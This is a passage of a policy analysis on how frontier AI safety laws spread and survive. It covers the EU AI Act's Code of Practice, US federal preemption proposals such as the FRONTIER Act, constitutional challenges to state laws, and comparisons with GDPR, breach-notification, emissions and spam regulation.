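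This evidence covers only four companies, so it only suggests that the Code changed what they write down. Meta also differs from the others in ways besides its refusal to sign. The change in practice looks small too. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no capability tiers for it, and expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring released models. A company that monitors its chatbot for influence operations probably does so in every country, but OpenAI was already taking down such operations in 2024.

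### Products held back from Europe

A company can also respond to a rule by keeping its product out of the market. There are several cases of this in Europe, and most of them have nothing to do with frontier safety:

- Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy.
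- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms open their systems to competitors. European iPhones got the features the following spring.
- In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It was then in a dispute with regulators over training AI on Europeans' public posts.
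- Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025 in a reduced form that could chat but not create images.

The companies cited privacy and competition law as their reasons for withholding models. No leading developer appears to have publicly blamed Article 55 or the Code's safety chapter for such a decision.

In April 2026 the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, as Landauro (2026) reported in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. Landauro gives no reason. The main model was probably Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited everywhere to selected partners and more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, so European law may have played no part.

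The Commission's reply matters more for the Brussels effect than the delay. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Anthropic's commitments under the Code include assessing and mitigating risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe". On this reading, a signatory cannot avoid the Code by launching only in America, although the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act.

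These cases also cast doubt on whether AI developers meet Bradford's condition that a company's conduct must be non-divisible. Training may be hard to divide between markets, but a company can easily release a model in some markets and not others. Meta's licence for some Llama models, for example, denied the licensed rights to people and companies based in the EU.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

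In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung asked which parts of the AI Act would spread beyond the EU. They worked from the Commission's original proposal, which had no separate rules for models with systemic risk. They tentatively concluded that both a de facto and a de jure effect were likely for parts of the regime, with a de facto effect especially likely among large American technology companies that sell what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants.

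They apply the condition of non-divisibility to each stage of development. If a rule changes an early stage, such as the choice of training data, a company would have to repeat most of the work to make two versions, so it will probably keep one. If a rule affects only the last stage, the company can easily comply in Europe alone, for example by telling only European users that they are talking to a machine.

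This reasoning suggests that the Article 55 duties will spread unevenly. Security for model weights will probably spread, because a company has one set of weights to protect and a thief in any country can steal them. Evaluation results will probably spread too, since a laboratory that has tested a model's biological knowledge before its European launch can use the result in America at no extra cost. Reports to the AI Office will probably stay in Europe. Whether safeguards spread will probably depend on their design, because a refusal trained into the model works everywhere, while the developer can switch off a separate filter by country.

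The record fits this reasoning fairly well. OpenAI updates Model Reports only for models covered by the AI Act but applies the same risk tiers to all its frontier models. Google raised the security standard for its models everywhere to a level similar to the Code's minimum. Google's change is the best candidate for a real Brussels effect, but Google does not attribute it to the Code. Google may instead have been catching up with Anthropic, which adopted a security standard meant to protect against comparable attackers in May 2025, two months before the Code appeared.

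The prediction that large American companies would go along with EU rules was right about signatures, except for Meta's. It is less clear whether the rules require much more than those companies already wanted. Alex Engler, writing for Brookings, expected the Act to affect many AI systems around the world but to have only a limited Brussels effect. For frontier models, his view fits the evidence so far better than the first prediction does.

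### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The laboratories began writing safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, and reports that four more developers had joined the original signatories of the Seoul commitments. A framework published in 2026 could therefore be a response to a law, the late fulfilment of a voluntary commitment or a routine revision.

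The companies also influenced the legislators. Anthropic claims that voluntary standards such as its own helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. It also says the Code's mandatory frameworks build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has an interest in saying so, but the resemblance is obvious. If legislators copied the companies' existing practice, companies may have changed very little to comply with the law.

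CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the laws in the EU, California, New York and South Korea also share the same pillars, including public disclosure, risk assessment and mitigation. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they hoped it would become a starting point for global standards. California's SB 53 became law less than three months after the Code appeared, and both drew on the same company policies, so SB 53 is weak evidence that the Code has become that starting point.

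Publication dates are weak evidence of which law prompted each company's document. Anthropic published its compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect, when the EU's duties had already applied for more than four months. California's law probably prompted that publication, since only SB 53 requires a company to publish the framework itself and not just a summary. OpenAI published its compliance document nearly five months after SB 53 took effect and about nine weeks before the Commission could impose fines, which suggests that the EU's rules prompted it. However, companies plan such documents months ahead, and a law can influence them well before its deadline.

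### What would count as clear evidence

The best evidence that a law has changed a company's behaviour beyond its own territory would be a practice that only that law requires, that the company did not follow before, and that it also follows where the law does not apply. A staggered launch could provide such evidence. Suppose a signatory releases a model in America on 1 September and in Europe on 1 October. The Code requires outside evaluation before the European release. An evaluation finished in August would also benefit American users, though no American law required it, while one finished in late September would protect only Europeans. Companies could show which happened by dating the evaluations in their system cards.

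The internal reporting channel that SB 53 requires for whistleblowers is a good place to look for a California effect. If Google DeepMind gave its London staff the same anonymous channel and monthly updates, that would be evidence of one, because British law doesn't require either. A framework from DeepSeek that covered SB 53's ten topics would be even stronger evidence, because California has almost no means of forcing DeepSeek to write one. Illinois's audits will offer a similar test from 2028, since a company might have its auditor examine only the Illinois duties or might pay for a review of its safeguards worldwide.

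Removing a rule could reveal more about its effect on companies than adopting it. If the Commission raised the threshold for systemic risk and signatories stopped running full assessments on models that fell below it, the rule was probably why they had run them. If the assessments continued, the companies must have had another reason for them, such as customers' expectations or their own concern about risk. It would be similar evidence, on a smaller scale, if a signatory left the Code and then dropped manipulation from its framework.

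Public frameworks will not be enough to show which safeguards a company switches off outside Europe, because they contain companies' promises and little about their actual practice. The AI Office receives the unredacted versions and can ask companies for this information, but only if it needs the answer to judge compliance with the Act.

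## How well each kind of law has survived political and legal attack

By early December 2026 no legislature had repealed a binding duty on frontier developers, and no court appears to have struck one down. Opponents have had more success against other AI laws, mostly before the duties took effect. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems six days before the first were due to apply, and Colorado replaced its AI Act less than seven weeks before its start date. The White House and members of Congress have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws, although each proposal in Congress has been narrower than the last.

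### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 as a simplification of the AI Act. Its main effect was to delay the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls medical equipment. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most uses, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, 12 months later than planned. The Commission had a practical reason for the delay as well as a political one, because the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

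The Omnibus did not weaken the duties on general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the amended Act, lists 11 changes and finds that none rolled back a rule already in force. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 had by then applied for almost a year. The presumption of systemic risk still begins at 10^25 operations, and the Commission's power to fine providers started on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus also expanded the Act by giving the AI Office exclusive authority over certain AI systems, according to netlaw.bg's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*, and by adding two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

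The survival of the EU's model duties in the Omnibus is only modest evidence of durability, because the Commission never proposed to cut them. They faced a harder test in July 2025, when more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and the model duties began a month later. By November it was proposing a delay for high-risk systems alone. The Code of Practice probably helped, since it gave model providers something to follow while the standards were late. European governments also had less reason to fight the model duties, because the heaviest ones fall on a few mostly American firms, while the duties on high-risk systems fall on thousands of European firms.

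### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has opposed EU digital regulation mainly through trade threats. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face retaliation, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI. The State Department also imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for much of the EU's technology law. Most of these actions concerned online platforms and digital taxes. On frontier models, the administration's main known complaint was that the Commission was pressing American companies to sign the Code.

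The United States cannot change EU law this way, but it can make European governments less willing to defend the law and the Commission less willing to enforce it. So far the Commission has kept to its timetable for AI models. It fined X under its platform rules in December 2025, and in August 2026 it sent its first questions to American AI developers within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Weaker enforcement would be hard to detect, however, because there is no public record when the Commission decides not to open a case.

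### What repeal of the AI Act would take

The EU adopted the AI Act under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers laws for the single market, and repeal would follow the same procedure. Only the Commission can formally propose it. The European Parliament would have to approve it, at first reading by a majority of the votes cast. The Council would also have to approve it, with votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any 13 governments could therefore block a repeal. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so they could block it with Denmark and Ireland.

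Amending the AI Act takes the same majorities as passing it did, so Article 55 has no special legal protection. The Omnibus amending the Act went from proposal to signature in less than eight months. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text it had agreed with the Council on 16 June, and the two institutions signed it on 8 July. Repealing the Act would be a public defeat for everyone who supported it, whereas a later deadline or a longer list of exemptions can be presented as simplification. The Commission can also raise the computing threshold without new legislation.

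Courts are a smaller threat to the Act. To have the EU's courts annul it, a company had to sue within about two months of the Act's publication in July 2024 and show that the Act concerned it individually. A company that is fined can still argue on appeal that the provision it broke was invalid.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate was using a budget procedure that excludes provisions without a real fiscal purpose, so its version made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. A state could have kept enforcing its laws by giving up the money.

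On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since Senator Ted Cruz, the measure's leading advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter moratorium had collapsed. Republican leaders then considered putting a similar clause in the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December.

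President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It instructed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband funding. According to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026), the order also directed the White House science office to recommend a law preempting state rules that conflict with the administration's policy.

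The order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. The task force has to persuade a court, as any private company would. The funding condition has more immediate force, but Congress decides what conditions attach to federal money, so a state that lost its funds could sue on the ground that the President had imposed a condition Congress had not set. The recommendation led to a White House framework on 20 March 2026, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and has no legal effect.

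New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws after the order. By late November 2026 the task force had not won a ruling against any state.

### Utah, Colorado and the FTC

The White House had more influence in Utah. On 12 February 2026 its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill's sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager. Like SB 53, HB 286 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. The bill would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users if minors could foreseeably access them,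 and allowed whistleblowers to sue.

Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House's letter against the bill had no legal force, but it came from a president of the Utah legislators' own party. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary and plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

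Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

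The lawsuits probably hastened this, but they were not the only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original Act, and the legislature had already postponed it from February to June 2026. The outcome set no precedent, so the next state to be sued will face the same arguments without knowing how a court would treat them.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind a state, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The FTC's theory also fits the frontier laws badly. The executive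 order had called for the FTC to consider state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers, on the reasoning that this would force companies to deceive customers, but SB 53 does not regulate what a model may say.

In these cases, lawmakers delayed or weakened only duties that had not yet taken effect. Likewise, nine months before the start date of New York's RAISE Act, an amendment removed its ban on deploying any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The duties already in force in the EU and California are intact. One likely reason is that companies save less from repeal once they have written frameworks and set up reporting channels. SB 53 is only 11 months old, so this pattern could easily break. If it holds, Illinois's audit requirement is the most exposed of the enacted duties, because it does not start until 2028.

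### The constitutional arguments against state frontier laws

The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. An opponent of SB 53 could point out that it has no territorial limit. A company that trained a model in Tennessee and used it only in Texas might still have to send risk summaries to California.

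California's best defense against the objection that its frontier AI law regulates conduct in other states is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, although nearly all of its pork came from other states. Producers argued that the ban controlled farming in those states. The Court upheld the ban and refused to treat state laws as almost always unconstitutional when they have effects outside the state. Frontier AI laws are easier to defend than the pork ban because they treat all developers alike and many of the affected companies are Californian.

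A court could still ask whether the burden on commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The statute would be most vulnerable when applied to conduct with almost no link to the state, such as a model that a British subsidiary trains and uses only in London. A court could exempt that conduct and leave the rest of the statute in force.

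The free-speech argument is probably more dangerous to the transparency duties. The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech, although courts are lenient when a state requires plain facts about a product. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two state laws on this ground. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The other required online services to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. A frontier developer could argue that having to publish a safety framework likewise forces it to express opinions on a disputed subject.

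The state would answer that those laws concerned opinions about lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Public companies already have to describe their business risks to investors. The leading laboratories also published frameworks voluntarily, which makes it harder for them to claim that writing one is too burdensome, though a company may still object to being compelled. Incident reporting is the safest duty because the reports are confidential and mostly factual. The published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable to legal challenge.

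Implied preemption means that federal law displaces state law even though Congress did not expressly say so. This can happen when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or when federal rules leave no room for state rules. All three require a federal law, and Congress has passed none on catastrophic risk from AI; the administration's preference for light regulation is only a policy. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not displace Virginia's ban on uranium mining, and the lead opinion warned against striking down state laws based on purposes that Congress never enacted.

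Opponents of state AI laws have a somewhat better argument based on foreign affairs. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the President had made with European governments. If the United States and China agreed on how to handle AI incidents, the Justice Department could argue that a state rule interfered with the agreement, though a requirement to report confidentially to a Californian office would hardly do so.

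None of these arguments has yet produced a known ruling on SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

### How the federal preemption clauses differ

Express preemption by Congress would make most of these arguments unnecessary. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have published two versions of a preemption clause, and Trahan has outlined a third.

A clause in the June 2026 discussion draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said it would displace a Californian law requiring summaries of training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It could also displace the three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier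 safety framework yet proposed, but net-negative because its preemption was so sweeping. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

The July bill narrowed the subject and dropped the time limit. Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop a state from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause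 targets.

The wording does not quite match the sponsors' intent. A court would probably apply the clause to the three existing statutes, because it also forbids states to "enforce" such laws and the summary names the targets. But a state attorney general would certainly argue that "new" means newer than the federal law, which would let those statutes survive. The clause is also too broad. It protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, so a state could not require incident reports from a developer that used no more than 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model, even though the federal bill would not require them either.

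Read literally, section 9(b) also leaves room for some state laws that are stricter than the ones it displaces. Under that reading, a state could still require every frontier model to have a shutdown mechanism, because such a rule involves no disclosure, audit or incident report. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, because the clause covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

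Another weakness is that the bill doesn't end preemption if the federal duties end. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, warns that a court could strike down the federal transparency rules on free-speech grounds and leave the preemption clause standing permanently. The risk is real because courts usually try to save the rest of a statute when one part is unconstitutional. Congress could remove this risk by adding a sentence that ends preemption if the federal duties end.

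Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace the clause with floor preemption, which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal standard. The outline still had no bill text at the end of the month.

### New York's 72-hour rule under each clause

Suppose Congress passes each version on 1 March 2027, two months after New York's duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours takes effect.

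| | June draft | Section 9(b) | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 72-hour rule | Perhaps suspended until 1 March 2030 | Void with no end date | Probably displaced, because the federal rule is at least as strict |
| A later New York rule setting 48 hours | Perhaps barred until 1 March 2030 | Void with no end date | Stands |
| California's 15-day rule | Perhaps suspended until 1 March 2030 | Void with no end date | Displaced |

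The June draft is the hardest to apply because it concerned the development of models, and New York could argue that reporting an incident after a model's release is not part of development. If that argument failed, the rule would return in 2030 without a new vote, provided New York had not repealed it.

Section 9(b) would end New York's rule on the day of enactment. The FRONTIER Act has its own 72-hour rule, but developers would report through a new channel, which the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have until 28 August 2027 to create. A developer whose model weights were stolen before the channel existed might have no American regulator to report to, unless lives were in imminent danger. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

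Once the federal channel existed, New York's incident-reporting rule would be void, but the state's Attorney General could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. The federal definition of an incident is also broader than New York's. But if the US Attorney General sued first, New York could not bring its own case over the same violation while the federal one was pending. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle cheaply.

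If federal law set only a floor, New York could keep any stricter rule, such as a 48-hour deadline from its Department of Financial Services, but there would be disputes over what counts as more protective. Illinois's audit duty depends on annual revenue above $500 million, while the federal one depends partly on AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. The Illinois law is therefore stricter for a developer with revenue of $600 million and AI spending of $400 million, but the federal law is stricter for one with revenue of $60 million and AI spending of $3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether courts should compare the laws as a whole, rule by rule or company by company. Comparing them company by company would keep the most protection but take the most work.

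### The case for one standard and the case for the states

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that a business operating nationwide needs consistent rules. He told a panel on 1 December 2026 that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it, and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, and counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted.

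These arguments are weaker for frontier developers than for the industry as a whole. About $561 billion of the estimated saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions and has little to do with incident reports from a few laboratories. Small businesses do not train models above 10^26 operations. The California, New York and Illinois laws are also so similar that one framework can satisfy all three, though that could change if more states add duties of their own.

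The better argument for federal law is that catastrophic risk crosses state lines and that Congress can create powers no state has, such as emergency orders. Fiefia opposes broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, while states kept authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His criticism of the three-year bar, that "three years is a lifetime in AI", applies even more strongly to section 9(b), which has no end date.

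Supporters of state authority argue that states acted because Congress did not, and that they can test different rules before Congress chooses one. Congress could learn from Illinois's audits, for example, whether such audits find anything. States could also enforce their own laws if an administration did not want to enforce a federal one. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections and let the courts settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules. Companies would then have roughly one standard, set at the level of the most demanding state.

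Governors of both parties have defended state authority, though mostly against broader proposals than section 9(b). In June 2025, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the ten-year moratorium. Florida's Ron DeSantis argued later that year that an executive order cannot preempt a state legislature. Among Democrats, Gavin Newsom of California, Kathy Hochul of New York and JB Pritzker of Illinois signed frontier laws, while Polis warned against a patchwork of state rules when he signed Colorado's AI law. The laws that Newsom and Hochul signed already allow their regulators to accept an equivalent federal incident report, so both governors would more easily accept a federal reporting rule with a working regulator than a ban on stricter state rules.

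## What earlier cases of regulation suggest

The duties on frontier developers are too new to show how such laws fare over time, but laws in other fields have had decades to spread or fail.

### Data protection in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018, two years after the EU adopted it. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, report that maximum fines under the earlier rules ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 across countries. The GDPR raised the limit to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

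Two campaign groups complained about Google to the French data protection authority within three days of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) taking effect, according to *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (EDPB, 2019), a notice from the board that coordinates the national authorities. On 21 January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million ($57 million) for failing to get valid consent to personalised advertising. *France hits Google with 50 million euro data consent fine* (Schmid, 2019) reported that this was France's first use of the regulation. The maximum fine, based on the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company (about $111 billion), would have been $4.4 billion, nearly 80 times the actual fine.

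Larger GDPR fines took years. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023. If the Commission followed the same timetable from August 2026, when its power to fine begins, it would first fine a frontier developer around the end of March 2027 and impose its first very large fine in autumn 2029. The comparison is rough because national authorities enforce the GDPR, and Ireland's takes the lead on most large American companies. The Commission alone supervises AI models, so it doesn't have to wait for another authority. But the data protection authorities had already enforced an earlier directive for two decades, while the AI Office started with no previous cases.

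Peukert and colleagues also measured how far the GDPR's influence spread. Most web pages contact other companies' servers for services such as advertising or visitor statistics, and those servers can collect data about the visitor. The researchers counted the outside servers that 110,706 websites contacted between May 2017 and November 2018, and estimated the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

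| Website's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside servers contacted | Outside servers that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Only the last row measures a Brussels effect, and the effect was brief. By mid-November 2018 the websites in that group were contacting more outside servers than before the GDPR. The researchers had no clean control group, and Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke two months before the GDPR took effect, could also have reduced requests to outside servers. But they found that requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal.

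In an earlier summary on the economic research site VoxEU, the same team suggested that websites cut back while they were unsure what the law meant, then relaxed as regulators published guidance. Frontier developers may also be at their most cautious now, before anyone knows how the AI Office will interpret "adequate" or "appropriate". If so, their new safety frameworks would be a poor guide to their conduct in 2030.

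The most popular websites, which are the most like frontier laboratories, changed least. Most of the reduction came from sites outside the world's 1,000 most popular, although the sample included only 599 of those 1,000, so the estimate for them is imprecise. Some large companies did choose to extend the rules. Microsoft, for example, announced in May 2018 that it would apply the GDPR to its consumer customers worldwide. Google, the largest supplier of the outside servers, lost less business than its competitors and gained market share. Frontier laws will probably favour the largest companies less than the GDPR did, because the laws' thresholds exempt most small companies.

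*Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2022) found that the economic literature on the GDPR had largely documented harm to firms. The benefits of privacy are harder to measure, and the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would be harder still. In November 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply, the European Commission proposed loosening parts of it.

### Data breach notification in the states

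California passed the world's first data breach law in 2002, according to *Data Breach Notification in the United States 2022 Report* by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group that had supported the bill. From 2003 companies had to tell Californians when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data. South Dakota and Alabama became the 49th and 50th states with such a law in 2018. Congress passed a breach law for health records in 2009 but no general one, although its members repeatedly introduced national bills. Dempsey's *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* describes the state laws as in effect "a nationwide rule", with variations.

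California's breach notification law spread to other states partly because its effect was visible. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. It agreed to tell about 110,000 people in other states only after a public outcry. Many legislatures passed notification laws soon afterwards, because their residents would otherwise not be told of such breaches.

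SB 53 lacks this mechanism, because companies send incident reports to a state office, which keeps them confidential. Other states also have less reason to copy it, because the laws of three states already reach nearly every leading American laboratory, whereas California's breach law did not protect residents of Alabama. A fourth frontier law would add little unless it went further than the others. Still, three states enacted frontier laws in about a year, much faster than breach laws spread at first.

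The breach laws also show that early definitions can last a long time. The first laws aimed to warn people about identity theft, so they covered little more than names combined with identity or account numbers. Dempsey notes that their definitions are still narrower than those in newer privacy laws. Hawaii's law covers a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or access to a financial account, so a leak of private messages would not trigger it. The three frontier laws share a definition of a critical safety incident that omits the theft of a model nobody has yet used, and that gap could last as long.

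Deadlines for reporting data breaches have stayed uneven too. In 2018 the law firm Mintz listed 10 days for notifying Puerto Rico's consumer department and 14 business days for a preliminary notice to Vermont's Attorney General, while Alabama's new law allowed 45 days to tell residents. Businesses have complained about the patchwork for two decades, but Congress has not replaced it. The same complaint about state frontier AI laws may be no more effective, although it now has White House support.

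### Vehicle emissions and federal permission

California needs federal approval for its car exhaust standards, but not for its breach notification law. The Clean Air Act normally bars states from setting standards for new vehicles, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025). Because California began controlling air pollution about a decade before the federal government, Congress let it apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver for each stricter standard. Other states may then adopt California's standard but may not write their own.

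In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the way strict standards spread from a state with a large market. Manufacturers adapt to keep selling there, and then have less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised national vehicle emission standards to roughly California's level and again let the state go further. The effect was not automatic, since manufacturers also sold separate "California cars" for years.

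The EPA has granted California more than 75 waivers, according to the California Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). It also says that administrations of both parties upheld the state's authority for 50 years. But the EPA refused a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and withdrew another in 2019. The next administration reversed each decision.

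In 2025 Congress passed three resolutions cancelling California's waivers for cars and trucks. The most important covered a rule that would have raised electric vehicles' share of new cars sold in California from 35% in 2026 to 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that a waiver is not a rule, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

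The EPA then tried to subject six older waivers, including one from 2009, to the same procedure. On 2 September 2026 a federal judge ordered the agency to restore the previous position while the case continued. As with the AI laws, opponents did better against requirements that were just starting than against established ones.

The frontier statutes are safer than the waivers in one respect. No federal agency had to approve SB 53, so Congress cannot cancel it by disapproving an agency's decision. It would instead have to pass a preemption law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. That advantage would disappear if Congress displaced state AI laws and let states apply for exceptions.

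### A federal floor and a federal ceiling

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets a national minimum wage and lets states set higher ones. The federal minimum last rose in July 2009, to $7.25 an hour. By January 2026, 30 states and the District of Columbia required more, and California's minimum was $16.90. The law let those states raise their minimums while Congress left the federal one unchanged, but workers in the other 20 states gained little from this.

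Floor preemption should work better for frontier AI than it has for wages. California's minimum wage does not raise pay in Texas, but a California rule requiring a laboratory to protect its model weights better would make Texans safer too. One strict state with jurisdiction over the main laboratories could raise the standard nationwide, at least for safeguards that a company cannot confine to one market.

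The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 limited how strictly states could regulate commercial email. In September of that year, California had passed a law banning unsolicited advertising by email unless the recipient had consented, with damages of $1,000 per message. President George W. Bush signed the federal act on 16 December, and it took effect on 1 January 2004, the day the Californian ban was due to start. The federal act let companies send advertising by email until the recipient asked them to stop. It also displaced state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsity or deception.

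California's consent rule therefore never applied, and no state has been able to require consent since. Anti-fraud rules survived, but companies and recipients have spent two decades in court arguing over what counts as deceptive. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act also lists subjects on which it would displace state law, with exceptions, and would probably produce similar disputes. A mistake in the federal rule would do more harm with AI than with spam, because email providers built filters that catch most spam whatever the law requires, and nobody has a comparable remedy for a stolen frontier model.

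### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The largest review of treaties, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), gives discouraging results. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 11 databases for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations, according to Hoffman's account in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). They then pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

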